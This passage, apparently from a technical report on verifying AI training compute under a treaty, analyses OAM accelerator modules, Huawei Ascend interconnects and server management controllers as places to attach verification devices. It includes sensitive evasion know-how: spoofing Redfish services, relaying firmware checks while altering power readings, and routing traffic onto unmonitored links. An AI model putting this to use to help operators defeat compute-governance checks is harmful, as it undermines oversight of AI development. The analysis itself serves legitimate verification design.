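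RoCE is a standard way for one device to read and write another's memory over Ethernet. Since Ethernet is an open standard, a device for Gaudi 3 could use ordinary network chips to receive the traffic and split it into messages. Its designers would still have to work out what the messages meant in a particular training run. For the MI300X, they would need receivers for a different signal, and they would have to either get AMD's documentation of Infinity Fabric or reverse-engineer the protocol. An interposer for both accelerators would need both sets of electronics.

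Reading only the PCIe lanes doesn't solve this, because the two boards carry accelerators' traffic with other servers over different lanes. On AMD's board, that traffic goes over PCIe, so a device there could in principle record how an accelerator works with the rest of a cluster. On Intel's board, it goes over Ethernet, so the device would receive the programs and data that the host sends to a Gaudi 3 but miss nearly all of the accelerator's communication with others during a large training run.

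AMD has also changed how it uses the lanes. In one supercomputer configuration of the earlier MI250X, the module had five Infinity Fabric links to other accelerators, two to the host processor, and a PCIe link to a network card (AMD, 2022). A device built to read the host's programs from the MI300X's PCIe link would receive network traffic on the PCIe link in this configuration.

Measuring power is much simpler. The main supply pins can carry 100 amps together, and even a 1,400-watt module at 54 volts draws only about 26 amps. One board could pass all the data lanes through and measure the current into either maker's accelerator. It would have to include the optional 12-volt supply, which can deliver up to 50 watts and which Intel's baseboard provides. The designers would need to test the board with Gaudi 3's faster lanes, since a connector that barely weakens AMD's 32-gigabit signals might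 weaken Intel's too much.

### Which accelerators use OAM

AMD's MI300X, MI350X and MI355X are all OAM modules, and Intel has used OAM for three generations of Gaudi. The newer products exceed the 1,000-watt limit in the 2023 draft. Kaplan gives 1,200 watts for a liquid-cooled Gaudi 3, and AMD gives 1,400 watts for the MI355X. A cooling design that only met the draft would therefore be inadequate for some of the modules a verifier would encounter. Intel also sells Gaudi 3 on an ordinary PCIe card, which doesn't use an OAM socket.

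The Chinese companies Baidu, Inspur and H3C contributed to version 2.0 of the standard, and Architects' Tech Alliance's *Open Acceleration Specification AI Server Design Guide (2023)* describes servers with up to eight OAM modules for training large models. It is less certain which Chinese accelerators use the module today, or in what numbers. Even if many do, each maker can run its own protocol between modules, as AMD and Intel do.

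OAM's future in America is doubtful. In 2026, AMD presented its MI455X accelerator with Helios, a rack-sized system, and it is unclear whether the MI455X still plugs into an OAM socket. The OAM working group had expected trouble from such systems. In August 2024 it posted a notice in the Open Compute Project's *OCP-SVR-OAI-Open_Accelerator_Infrastructure* (2023), saying that its activity had fallen and that new designs were outgrowing OAM in power and scale. Large customers increasingly wanted racks built to their own requirements, with different connections in each. The group proposed a survey and a workshop to decide its next steps. The Open Compute Project's *Server* page now describes a dozen sub-projects and workstreams, but not the OAM group. A verifier who designed for OAM 2.0 would cover many existing servers but perhaps few future ones.

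### Reserved pins, debugging and the management bus

OCP has given the 11 reserved pins no function, so there is no reason to expect a useful signal on them in existing accelerators. Before a verification module could use them, OCP would have to agree on a function, and each maker would have to redesign its accelerator module, and possibly the chip, to send evidence to those pins. The number of reserved pins has also fallen, from 39 in version 1.5.

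The management bus already carries sensor readings, error reports and the identity of the accelerator and its firmware. OCP recommends that power readings be accurate to within 2%. A verification module on the bus could check these readings against its own measurement of the current.

The bus is far too slow for AI data. OCP prefers a clock of 1 megahertz, which allows at most about 1 megabit per second. Even if the firmware allowed it, copying the 192 gigabytes of memory on an MI300X would take

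192 × 8 × 1,000 megabits ÷ 1 megabit per second ≈ 1.5 million seconds, or about 18 days.

The contents of the memory would have changed many times by then. The replies also differ between makers. The Open Compute Project's *OCP GPU Accelerator Management Interfaces* describes a wide variety of management interfaces "with little commonality", so a verification module would need some firmware for each maker even with the open accelerator module.

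The debugging pins offer deeper access, including copies of memory and the processor's registers. But the same access may let a device alter memory or the running program, so the verification module could be used for sabotage. OCP requires makers to disable such access remotely, and to restore it only for someone who is physically present or has cryptographic authorisation. A data-centre owner would have good reason to refuse this access to an inspector's device.

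### Giving up one of the eight positions

A verification module the size and shape of an OAM could also replace one accelerator and plug directly into the baseboard. The remaining seven accelerators would still plug directly into their sockets. The module would have much more space and power than an interposer, and on a fully connected board it would also have a link to each remaining accelerator.

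The server would lose one of its eight accelerators, or 12.5%. The owner would need 8/7 as many servers, or about 14% more, to restore the lost capacity, not counting the verification modules themselves. That is well above Petrie and Aarne's 5% guide for ordinary regulation, though below their 20% for a scheme with strong government support. Some jobs would lose more than an eighth of their accelerators, because developers often divide each layer of a model equally among two, four or eight accelerators, and a job that cannot run on seven might have to run on four.

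For this price, the module would still not receive the traffic between the other accelerators. A fully connected board with eight positions has

8 × 7 ÷ 2 = 28 links.

Seven of these end at the verification module. The other 21 connect accelerators directly to each other, so their data never passes through the module. A switch could copy that data to the module, but only if the board had a switch and its maker or operator configured it to do so.

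The position is better suited to reading memory. Gaudi 3's neighbour links already use RoCE, so a module with standard Ethernet ports might be able to request the contents of an accelerator's memory directly. At 75 gigabytes per second, reading all 128 gigabytes would take about 1.7 seconds. Reading an MI300X's memory would take 3 seconds, but AMD would probably have to add support for a device that is not one of its own accelerators. These links are hardly faster than PCIe, but the replies do not pass through the host or its switches, where an operator could alter them.

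The accelerator still has to let the module read its memory, and software on the host normally arranges that permission. An operator could expose one region of memory and keep the forbidden training run in another. To prevent this, the accelerator's firmware would have to open all of its memory to the module, so the verifier would again need the chip maker's cooperation and have to trust the firmware.

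### How the options fare on the five tests

Mechanically, an interposer could fit any OAM 2.0 module if the server had room to raise the cooling parts. Older OAM sockets would need a second design. A module installed in place of an accelerator avoids the height problem, and its builders could follow the published dimensions without needing anything from AMD or Intel.

Both kinds of device could use the same supply pins in AMD's and Intel's servers, and the same electronics for PCIe and the management bus. The data lanes need different receivers, and any device that reads them has to handle Infinity Fabric on AMD's board and Ethernet on Intel's. Of the devices considered here, only the power-measuring interposer avoids the protocol problem completely, but it provides the weakest evidence.

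As with the SXM interposer, an operator could unscrew any of these devices and leave it running elsewhere. The operator would have more reason to do this if the verification module took one of the eight accelerator positions, because replacing it with an accelerator would increase the server's computing power by a seventh. The baseboard would still work after the swap, since it was built for eight accelerators. Inspectors would need a tamper-evident seal over the whole baseboard, including all eight positions.

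## How are Huawei's Ascend accelerators mounted and connected?

Public documents don't seem to establish whether Huawei's training accelerators use a socket or, if they do, what kind. Huawei has given much more detail about how the accelerators communicate. The ports that carry training traffic to other servers are on the accelerator itself, so there is no separate network card on that route for a verifier to replace.

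Some data centres already mix Huawei's servers with those of other makers. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Shanghai site with ten eight-accelerator servers. Four hold Huawei's 910B, two hold chips from the Chinese maker Muxi, two hold NVIDIA's H20, and two hold AMD accelerators. A verifier at this site would have to deal with accelerators from four makers.

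### Cards, servers and SuperPoDs

Huawei sells its accelerators, or NPUs (neural-network processing units), under the name Ascend. The first one for training was the 910, in 2019. The 910B and 910C followed, in products that Huawei labels A2 and A3, and the 950 entered commercial use in 2026. Huawei's *Ascend Product Overview* lists cards, servers and SuperPoDs (systems of one or more racks whose accelerators share a scale-up network).

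The table gives examples of each type. The figures for the two oldest products come from Huawei's *Atlas 300T Training Card* and Huawei (2021), those for the Atlas 350 come from Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, and the rest come from Huawei's product pages.

| Type | Product | Accelerators | Power | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe card | Atlas 300T | One 910 | Up to 300 W | The server's airflow |
| PCIe card | Atlas 350 | One 950PR | Under 600 W | The server's airflow |
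| Server | Atlas 800 (model 9000) | Eight 910s | 5.6 kW | Air or liquid |
| Server | Atlas 650E | Eight 950DTs | Up to 14.5 kW | Air |
| SuperPoD cabinet | Atlas 950 | 64 950DTs | About 100 kW | Liquid and air |

The cards are the easy case because they plug into a standard PCIe slot. A designer could put an interposer between card and slot without Huawei's help. But the cards can also send data without going through the slot. The Atlas 300T has its own 100-gigabit Ethernet port, and the Atlas 350 has a connector that links up to four cards directly. In a group of four, this connector gives each card 318 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, compared with 128 over PCIe. A device in the slot could therefore miss most of the data the cards exchange with each other.

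The larger training systems use modules. Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD* calls the 910C generation's module HiAM. Each module contains two processors, and each server or node holds eight modules. Huawei's job scheduler therefore counts 16 processors per server, while an inspector who opened the server would count eight modules. A treaty that limited the number of accelerators would have to specify whether the limit applied to processors or modules.

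### Is the module an OAM?

The evidence that the 910B follows the open standard is weak. EvoKernel's *昇腾 910B*, an unsigned database, labels it "OAM", but no Huawei document appears to confirm this. The database also shows the 910B's scale-up links going through a switch, while Huawei's *Atlas 200T A2 Box16/Atlas 200I A2 Box16 Heterogeneous Subrack* describes a machine of the same generation whose 16 processors form two separate rings of eight.

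The name of the 910C's module, HiAM, suggests a Huawei design, but the module could still fit a common socket. For the 950DT, Huawei publishes the outer dimensions of the Atlas 650E but not how the accelerators attach to the board. They might be on detachable modules or soldered down.

Huawei does publish such details for products that customers build into their own equipment. The Atlas 200, a small module for cameras and robots, measures 52.6 by 38.5 millimetres, weighs 30 grams and has a 144-pin connector, according to Huawei's *Atlas AI Computing Solution Data* (2021). Customers buy the training servers complete, so they don't need the same information.

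The module's supply voltage is also missing. TechInsights puts the original 910 at 310 watts, and EvoKernel gives 400 for the 910B. For the 950DT, the Atlas 650E's maximum input sets a rough upper limit:

14,500 watts ÷ 8 ≈ 1,800 watts per accelerator.

The true figure must be lower, because the same input also powers two processors, the memory and the fans. If it were 1,000 watts, an interposer would have to carry 21 amps at 48 volts but 83 amps at 12 volts. A designer needs to know the voltage to choose the connector and the copper thickness.

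Anyone with a server and permission to open it could settle most of this in a day. They could check the module against OAM's dimensions with calipers and find the supply voltage with a multimeter, much as bbenchoff did for NVIDIA's SXM2. Until then, a designer should assume that Huawei's modules need their own interposer. Even if the modules use an OAM socket, Huawei could still choose the protocol on most of the data lanes.

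### Inside a CloudMatrix384 node

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), by Huawei's own engineers and the company SiliconFlow, is the best public description of a large Huawei system. The system has 384 NPUs and 192 of Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Twelve racks hold 48 nodes in total, and four more hold switches. Lockwood identifies CloudMatrix384 as the Huawei Cloud version of the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, of which Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 by September 2026.

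Each node has eight Ascend 910 NPUs, four Kunpeng processors and seven switch chips on board. Three networks leave it.

| Network | What uses it | How it leaves the node | Separate card at the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UB (Unified Bus), the scale-up network | NPUs and Kunpeng processors | From the seven on-board switch chips | No |
| RDMA, the scale-out network | NPUs only | From an interface on each NPU die | No |
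| VPC (virtual private cloud), the ordinary data-centre network | Kunpeng processors | Through the Qingtian card | Yes |

**UB.** Each NPU contains two dies, and each die has seven transceivers for UB. Each of the seven switch chips has 16 links to a second tier of switches in the other racks, so the number of UB links leaving a node is

7 × 16 = 112.

The 48 nodes together have 5,376 such links, and the second tier has the same number of ports (112 switch chips with 48 ports each). A full system therefore has no free port in the second tier, so a verifier would have to disconnect one of a node's links to plug in an extra device there.

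Much of the scale-up traffic on CloudMatrix384 leaves the node, unlike in an eight-accelerator NVIDIA server. Zuo and colleagues can spread the DeepSeek-R1 model over 320 dies, or 160 NPUs in 20 nodes. If every NPU exchanged equal amounts of data with every other, 152 of the other 159 would be in different nodes, and about 96% of the traffic would travel over cables between racks. A device on those cables could observe a large job well, but it would miss anything an operator kept within one node.

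CloudMatrix384 connects NPUs in different SuperPoDs using RoCE, the version of **remote direct memory access (RDMA)** that Gaudi 3 also uses.

These ports belong to the NPU, and Huawei has kept this arrangement across generations. The original 910 had two 100-gigabit Ethernet ports on a companion die in its package, according to TechInsights. Huawei advertises the Atlas 300T as working "without the need for external NICs", and on the Atlas 650E it routes a 400-gigabit connection directly from each NPU. This route therefore has no network card, which is Petrie and Aarne's preferred place for a third-party device, but a verifier could still attach something to the cable.

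In the first-generation Atlas 800, the eight Ascend 910 chips have 16 Ethernet ports, two per chip, but only eight ports are available outside the case. The other eight may be unused or serve some internal purpose. An inspector would need to know which, since an operator might be able to wire up an unused one.

**VPC.** One of the four Kunpeng processors hosts the Qingtian card, a data processing unit with its own network interfaces. The card handles storage, management and outside services. It also runs the software agents that allocate the node's resources and configure its UB and RDMA links. A device in its place could monitor training data arriving from storage and saved copies of the model leaving, but not traffic between the NPUs. Zuo and colleagues call it a card but don't give its shape or connector, so it is unknown whether another company's board would fit.

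### Operators can choose which network carries a job

A scheduler setting, sp-block, divides a job on the Atlas 900 A3 into what Huawei calls logical SuperPoDs. Nodes in the same logical SuperPoD communicate over the scale-up network, while nodes in different ones use RoCE. In Huawei's example, a 64-processor job with sp-block set to 32 becomes two logical SuperPoDs connected by RoCE. An operator who raised sp-block to 64 could presumably move all traffic between the two onto the scale-up network, where a device on the RoCE cables would not receive it.

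In principle, 384 accelerators can train a model together without using RDMA. Newer systems make this blind spot larger. Lockwood reports that Huawei planned the Atlas 950 SuperPoD for up to 8,192 NPUs, about half as many accelerators as Meta used for Llama 3, although Huawei's product page now gives a maximum of 1,024.

How the host's instructions reach the accelerators is less clear. Huawei's *Ascend Product Models* describes the A2 and A3 training products as PCIe devices to which the host sends AI tasks. But Zuo and colleagues say that UB switches connect the Kunpeng processors and NPUs, and they present UB as a way for systems to avoid relying on PCIe to couple host and accelerator. Both connections may exist. A verifier who recorded only PCIe traffic would need proof that the host could not send programs over UB instead.

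### From HCCS to UnifiedBus

HCCS is Huawei's older proprietary link between processors. TechInsights describes three HCCS ports on the original 910, each running at 30 gigabytes per second, enough to connect four chips directly to one another. Huawei also used HCCS between CPUs. *鲲鹏S920S08模组*, Huawei's data sheet for a Kunpeng module, lists an HCCS interface of 240 gigabits per second, or the same 30 gigabytes per second.

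UnifiedBus (UB) is the successor, but Huawei's names overlap. In its scheduling guide for the 910C SuperPoD, Huawei calls the links between modules and between nodes HCCS, but describes them under a heading about UnifiedBus. Zuo and colleagues call the network UB. An outsider can't tell from the names alone whether that generation has one protocol or two.

*UB-mesh* (Liao, 2025) presents UB as a replacement for many protocols, including PCIe, NVLink and RoCE. Any high-speed port on a chip can connect to any kind of device, and processors can read and write remote memory with ordinary load and store instructions. This memory access might help a verifier, because a module with a UB port could in principle read an accelerator's memory directly. However, the flexible ports also make evasion easier, because an operator may be able to reassign a port that the verifier is not watching.

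On the Ascend 950, PCIe and Ethernet share lanes with UB. Lockwood, drawing on Huawei's white paper, reports that the chip has 18 UB ports of four lanes each, with a total bandwidth of 2,016 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, or 112 per port. A full sixteen-lane PCIe link occupies four of these ports, and the chip's two Ethernet connections together occupy two.

Huawei's figures for the Atlas 650E make it possible to work out how the ports are divided. A single server gives each accelerator 784 gigabytes per second of UB bandwidth, and two servers joined together give 1,680:

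784 ÷ 112 = 7 ports, one for each other accelerator in the server.

1,680 ÷ 112 = 15 ports, one for each other accelerator in the pair.

The 400-gigabit Ethernet connection takes a sixteenth port. That leaves two ports, or eight lanes, for the host. A full PCIe link needs sixteen lanes, so in a joined pair the host must use either a narrower PCIe link or UB. If it uses UB, a PCIe device would receive none of the host's instructions.

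A device in the middle of a UB link would also have to be very reliable. Liao warns that an optical link that flickers for more than 100 milliseconds can make a chip fail, because a processor waiting for remote memory may lock up. To prevent this, Huawei resends the data over alternative optical paths. A verification device would have to cover those paths too, or an operator could interrupt the monitored path to move traffic onto an unmonitored one.

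### Could an outsider build a compatible device?

Huawei announced in September 2025 that it was opening the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification and invited other companies to build on it. This makes UnifiedBus a better target for an independent designer than NVLink or AMD's Infinity Fabric. But the more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 systems already in service use UnifiedBus 1.0, according to Lockwood, so a device built to the 2.0 specification might not work with them.

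For the 950 generation, the Ethernet version (UBoE) is the most promising to monitor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* reports that it runs over standard Ethernet, so an outsider could probably capture its traffic with ordinary network chips and use the specification to separate it into messages, as with the RoCE traffic of Intel's Gaudi 3.

Native UB is harder. The 950's lanes run at 112 gigabits per second through Huawei's own transceiver design, so a compatible device would need receivers that work with it, and its builders would have to test them on real machines. If they succeeded, a single port could copy the 96 gigabytes of memory on an Atlas 650E accelerator in

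96 gigabytes ÷ 56 gigabytes per second ≈ 1.7 seconds,

since half of the port's 112 gigabytes per second runs in each direction. But, as with PCIe, the accelerator's firmware and the host's software would decide how much of the memory the device could read.

### What a treaty would have to supply

The missing mechanical details would delay a module by only weeks or months, because engineers can get them by measuring a sample. Missing information about the chip is more serious. If a die has an undocumented port or an alternative route for instructions, the designers might build a working module that can be bypassed, and measuring the connector would not reveal the mistake.

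Published performance figures may not be enough for a verifier to estimate total training computation from power use or running time. The estimate requires a reliable conversion factor, but Li and colleagues give two values for the 910B's usable computing capacity that differ by about 31%, one calibrated on real machines and the other projected from data sheets. Using the wrong value could shift a treaty limit by nearly a third. Li and colleagues are promoting their own metering system, and they concede that outsiders cannot reproduce the calibrated value from data sheets.

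Huawei would therefore have to supply at least one complete server of each generation for inspectors to dismantle, along with the module drawings, pin assignments and supply voltages. It would also have to supply the UnifiedBus 1.0 documents and a map of where every high-speed port on the chip leads. For memory evidence, it would have to add or document a way for the firmware to let the module read all of the memory. Inspectors would have to check these documents against randomly chosen servers from working data centres, and even then would have difficulty ruling out a hidden function inside the chip.

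This access would have to continue, since Huawei aims to release a new generation every year and expects the first 960 chips in early 2027. The Atlas 960E SuperPoD moves optical components much closer to the processors. According to Lockwood, about 5,500 of these components replace 48,000 separate optical modules, which may leave fewer places to attach a device to UB traffic. China would presumably demand the same documents from NVIDIA, and both companies would worry about competitors seeing them.

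### The five tests on Huawei's hardware

Only the PCIe cards have a known socket, supply voltage and pin positions. An interposer under a HiAM module may be possible, but there isn't enough public information to design one.

Huawei is more open than NVIDIA on protocols. RoCE is an open standard, Huawei has opened UnifiedBus 2.0, and ordinary Ethernet equipment can carry UBoE. For machines already in service, HCCS and UnifiedBus 1.0 remain the obstacle. Reading temperatures and power through the management controller also requires Huawei's own firmware commands.

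UB offers the best evidence because it carries the exchanges within a SuperPoD and may give access to memory. It is also the most expensive place to attach a module, since 112 links leave each CloudMatrix384 node and more traffic stays inside the node. The RDMA cables are easier to monitor, but they carry only traffic that the operator sends between SuperPoDs or chooses to divide between logical SuperPoDs.

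The Qingtian card is the only separate card that Zuo and colleagues describe at a network exit. An operator could not simply remove it, because the node depends on it for storage and management. But the operator could hide a training run's internal traffic without removing the card, because the NPUs exchange that traffic over UB and RDMA, and none of it has to pass through the card.

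## What can the management controller see, and could the module replace it?

A server's management controller can report how much power each accelerator draws and which firmware it runs, but the controller never receives the data that the accelerator processes. It uses published protocols that several makers share, so one verification module could probably collect at least power and temperature readings from many different servers. But the operator controls most of the parts that produce and carry these readings.

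### How the controller works

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets an administrator run a server remotely, even when the server's main processors are off or have crashed. It reads sensors, restarts the machine, detects the devices inside, updates firmware and records errors, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing the Project Argus Datacenter-ready Secure Control Module design specification* (2023).

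The BMC has its own processor, memory and storage, and runs on standby power, a small supply that stays on when the rest of the server is off. It connects to the circuit boards, fans and power supplies over management buses, usually I2C, an old and slow two-wire bus, or its faster successor, I3C.

The BMC also has its own network port. In its guide to the DGX GB200 rack, NVIDIA describes a management network that is separate from the ones for storage and training traffic. Each of the 18 compute trays has a BMC and two network cards with BMCs of their own, and each of the nine switch trays has one. One rack therefore contains

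18 × 3 + 9 = 63 BMCs.

Boards that hold several accelerators usually have their own controller, which manages the accelerators and reports to the server's BMC. In *GPU Profiles for Hyperscale Use Cases*, Sathappan, Ramachandran and Wu call it the accelerator management controller and place one on every HGX-style baseboard. NVIDIA calls it the HMC, and AMD calls it the SMC. We call it the accelerator controller here.

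### How a power reading reaches the operator

On a board with eight accelerators, a reading of one accelerator's power typically takes this route:

1. Sensors on the accelerator module measure current and voltage, and firmware converts them into watts.
2. The accelerator controller requests the figure over a management bus, and the accelerator's firmware replies.
3. Software on the controller adds a name and a unit. In OpenBMC, an open-source BMC firmware, NVIDIA's code also labels the reading as belonging to a GPU.
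4. A small web server on the controller presents the reading as part of a text record.
5. The server's BMC merges that record into its own description of the whole machine, as DMTF's *DSP2090* recommends.
6. The operator's monitoring software requests the record over the management network and stores it.

OpenBMC developers tested a similar route on a GB200 system. They requested one GPU's memory temperature from a web address and received the sensor's record.

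After the power reading leaves the accelerator, it passes through two computers that the operator administers. If the operator changed the BMC's firmware to subtract 300 watts from every reading, nothing in the final record would reveal the change.

### The protocols, from the wire up

Most of the protocols on this route come from DMTF, an industry standards body. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, by Blocker, Bodner and colleagues from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Google, sets out how accelerators should use them.

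The Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP) delivers messages between devices. The same message can travel over several kinds of bus, including I2C, I3C, PCIe and USB. The server's BMC assigns an address to every device.

PLDM, the Platform Level Data Model, defines what the messages mean, including how a device describes a sensor, what unit a reading is in, and how a controller changes a setting or installs new firmware. Blocker and colleagues require sensors for temperature, power, voltage regulators and general health, wherever the hardware has them.

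The management controller uses SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model, to identify a device and check its firmware. The controller requests the device's certificate and sends it a random number. The device signs the number with a secret key, which proves that it is the device the certificate names. The controller then requests signed hashes of the device's firmware and compares them with the hashes of approved versions. Blocker and colleagues require the device to hash its firmware again for each request.

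The remote interface can be IPMI, which is an older set of compact commands, or Redfish, which presents each part of the server as a text record at a web address. A talk abstract published by DMTF describes Redfish as a replacement for IPMI, but many servers still support both.

| Layer | What it does | What is standard | Where the maker's own part begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2C, I3C, PCIe or USB | Carries the signal | Voltages and timing | Which devices share a bus |
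| MCTP | Addresses and delivers messages | Message header and address allocation | A message type set aside for makers |
| PLDM | Describes sensors, settings and firmware updates | Units, sensor types and update procedure | Data with no standard sensor type |
| SPDM | Checks identity and firmware | Challenges, signatures and hashes | The maker's certificates and list of approved firmware |
| IPMI | Older remote interface | Basic commands | Extra commands, such as NVIDIA's for direct access to I2C |
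| Redfish | Newer remote interface | Names and types of common fields | Sections labelled "Oem" |

Blocker and colleagues want as much as possible to go through PLDM but accept that vendor-specific messages are "unavoidable". They specify a common header for these messages, with one field for the vendor's identity and another for the vendor's message type. NVIDIA uses a header of this kind in its OpenBMC code with its own codes, such as 21 for the accelerator's default boost clock and 32 for its slot in the rack.

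Because this code is public, an outsider could build a module that requests the same data. But the code doesn't document everything, and NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists a telemetry catalogue and a management specification for the Hopper HGX board only by their NVOnline numbers.

AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA have agreed on a Redfish profile for accelerator baseboards, which sorts fields into required, recommended and optional. Sathappan and colleagues describe a tool that checks whether a product complies. *Aggregating the Redfish Model for Expansion Modules* (Raineri and Ramachandran, 2025) announced work on a broader standard for whole servers with GPUs, which was only beginning at the time. Intel and Huawei are not on the profile group's list of members. Intel's *Redfish Data Model for Gaudi 3* departs from the OCP specification for PCIe data and notes that the specification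 needs correcting.

### What each maker's accelerators report

The table compares Intel's data model with NVIDIA's OpenBMC code and the nearest public equivalents for AMD and Huawei. The AMD entries come from a software library that runs on the host processor and requires AMD's driver. AMD's accelerator controller also has a Redfish interface and probably offers similar data. The Huawei entries come from openUBMC's *GPU Adaptation Guide for Specification 1.0*. They are only a rough guide to Huawei's training servers, because the document covers PCIe cards and a BMC firmware related to Huawei's own.

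| | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel Gaudi 3 | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Current power, peak power and energy | Power cap | Power in watts | Supported for cards in general |
| Temperature | GPU and its memory | Yes | Standard sensors with alarm limits | NPU cores, HBM and board |
| Utilisation | Not in the public code cited here | Usage and clock speeds | Share of the device and of HBM in use | Not stated |
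| Memory errors | Not in the public code cited here | Not stated | Detailed counts for each HBM stack | Not stated |
| Firmware identity | Driver version | Firmware information | Firmware source and status of signing keys | Firmware version |
| Sampling rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Intel's list is the most useful to a verifier. It includes the amount of HBM in use, which would help distinguish an idle accelerator from one that holds part of a large model. In Intel's example, the accelerator has 672 megabytes in use and about 130 gigabytes free, so it is almost certainly not training anything large.

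Even a standard field can mean different things on different products. Intel reports the utilisation of the whole device in a Redfish field called BandwidthPercent. A module that read the same field on another accelerator would need to know what that maker reports in it. Intel also puts its power readings for each accelerator in an "Oem" section, so software that reads only the standard fields would miss them.

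Blocker and colleagues require accelerator cards to support one sensor reading per second. An accelerator's power can change within milliseconds, but readings a second apart can't show a pattern that repeats faster than every two seconds. They would show when a long training run started and stopped, but probably wouldn't be detailed enough to identify the kind of model. An energy sensor helps measure total use because its running sum includes the energy used between readings.

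Storing the readings is easy. If each of the 72 accelerators in a rack supplied ten readings a second of eight bytes each, the total would be

72 × 10 × 8 = 5,760 bytes per second, or about 0.5 gigabytes per day.

Even a very small module could hash and keep all of this.

### OpenBMC, proprietary firmware and Huawei's systems

A module that works with a BMC depends on the BMC's firmware. An advantage of OpenBMC is that both sides can read its source code. NVIDIA engineers write much of its support for NVIDIA accelerators, and George Liu, from the Chinese server maker IEIT Systems, has contributed to the same code. AMD's accelerator controller for the MI300X also runs OpenBMC, according to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025).

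OpenBMC can also reduce the number of versions. Cloudflare uses one firmware image for several server designs, and the image loads a description of the server it is running on. A verification module could use the same method, with one program and a separate description for each server design. Somebody would still have to write and check those descriptions. For example, Google's configuration for the GB200 contains many sensor types that are specific to NVIDIA.

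Public source code doesn't prove what a particular BMC is running, because the operator can compile a modified version and install it. An inspector would need to compare a signed hash of the installed firmware with a hash of the agreed version, and to trust the chip that produced the signature.

Proprietary products, such as Dell's iDRAC and HPE's iLO, also support Redfish, but outsiders can't inspect most of their code. Huawei's equivalent is iBMC. A foreign verifier could use its documented Redfish fields, but would need the source code to find out how the firmware derives their values.

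openUBMC is more open. Its guide explains how to add a new accelerator card by writing a file that describes the card's identity, sensors, alarms and cooling. openUBMC already supports NVIDIA's own management protocol for cards, SMBPBI, so a new NVIDIA card should need only a configuration file. Cards from other makers need changes to the program itself. It would be a mistake, then, to assume that Chinese BMC firmware needs more work to support American accelerators than Chinese ones.

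### A module that listens beside the BMC

The least intrusive design leaves the BMC in place. The module could connect to the management network and request readings over Redfish through a read-only account. It would need no room inside the server, and one module could cover all 63 BMCs in a GB200 rack. Most of the differences between servers that the module would have to handle would be in software.

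This design is also the easiest to spoof. A short program can imitate a Redfish service because it only has to return plausible text. The operator could connect the module to 63 imitations and run the real rack elsewhere. Encrypting the connection would prove only that the replies came from a BMC with the right key, and the operator would have access to the BMC.

A wire tap inside the server would let the module read messages without relying on the BMC's software. I2C is slow enough for cheap electronics to record every message, and a tap that only listens can't send commands. But the most detailed data might not travel over I2C. On boards with several accelerators, Blocker and colleagues put only urgent readings, such as power and temperature, on I2C or I3C. Everything else goes over a network connection between the accelerator controller and the BMC, and they may encrypt it.

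A tap also records only what the BMC requests, so it would record no power readings if the BMC stopped requesting them. The module could make its own requests, but two controllers on one bus can interfere with each other. Blocker and colleagues forbid this arrangement for the memory chip that holds a card's serial number, saying it makes the system less reliable.

### A module that takes the BMC's place

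A module that replaced the management controller could send its own queries and run SPDM checks directly. It could also record the accelerators' serial numbers and report any changes, as openUBMC already does for cards. In some systems the controller is a separate card, so it could be replaced without replacing the main circuit board.

Replacing the accelerator controller would be better than replacing the server's BMC, because it leaves one fewer computer between the module and the accelerators. The controller is often easy to reach. ServeTheHome found that AMD's controller card slides out of the MI300X baseboard after a few screws are removed. In a Lenovo GB200 server, two thumbscrews hold NVIDIA's HMC card. But the two cards are different products, so a module would need a separate adapter for each.

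The firmware would be harder to replace than the card. The HMC software for NVIDIA's GB300 comes in a package labelled "prod-signed", which suggests the existing controller accepts only firmware with NVIDIA's signature. A new card with its own processor would avoid that check, but the rest of the system might reject an unrecognized controller. The new card's builders would also need the management specification that NVIDIA keeps on its partner portal.

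The module would also have to take over the controller's duties. In servers from Oxide, an American company, the equivalent of the BMC is fully responsible for reading temperatures and adjusting the fans. According to openUBMC's guide, a GPU without its own cooling policy may overheat or make the fans run too fast. A replacement module would therefore need the right cooling policy for every server it controlled. Unlike a fault in a device that only gathers evidence, a fault in this module could stop or damage the server.

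One compromise is to put two processors on the same card. The operator's processor would run the server, and the verifier's would receive a copy of the traffic on the management buses. The verifier would not be responsible for cooling, but the operator would still choose which readings to request unless both sides agreed on a fixed schedule.

### Can a verifier believe the readings?

Even a perfect replacement for the BMC would receive most of its figures from other components. For example, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the BMC on the BlueField network card measures supply voltages with its own converter but receives the card's temperature as a message from another part. A verification module could also measure voltages directly, but an accelerator's supply voltage stays almost constant whatever it is doing, so the module would need a current sensor too.

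The BMC may depend on the host to identify the hardware. In openUBMC's usual method, the host's start-up firmware reports a card's bus address, and the BMC uses that address to look up what the card is. An operator who changed the start-up firmware might be able to hide a card from the BMC or make the BMC misidentify it.

SPDM partly addresses this objection, because if the accelerator signs its own identity and firmware hashes, the operator can't forge them by changing the BMC. But the SPDM commands that Blocker and colleagues require don't sign ordinary sensor readings. An operator could put a small relay on the management bus that forwarded identity checks to the real accelerator but altered its power readings. SPDM's optional secure sessions could prevent this if the accelerator's maker supported them for sensor data.

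Signatures then make trust in the readings depend on the accelerator's maker rather than its operator. A Chinese operator of NVIDIA accelerators would have to defeat NVIDIA's signing system to install false firmware, but the Chinese government could more easily compel Huawei to sign it. The US government would therefore have more reason to believe readings from NVIDIA accelerators in China than from Huawei's.

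Another answer is to compare many readings. The power of all the parts in a rack should add up to what its power shelves deliver. NVIDIA gives the GB200 rack's power as about 120 kilowatts. If the sum and the measured total can differ by 2%, the unexplained power is

120,000 × 0.02 = 2,400 watts,

or enough for two 1,200-watt accelerators. The comparison would expose a rack in which half the accelerators were secretly busy, but it needs at least one total that the operator can't alter, such as a separate measurement outside the server.

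### What the BMC misses

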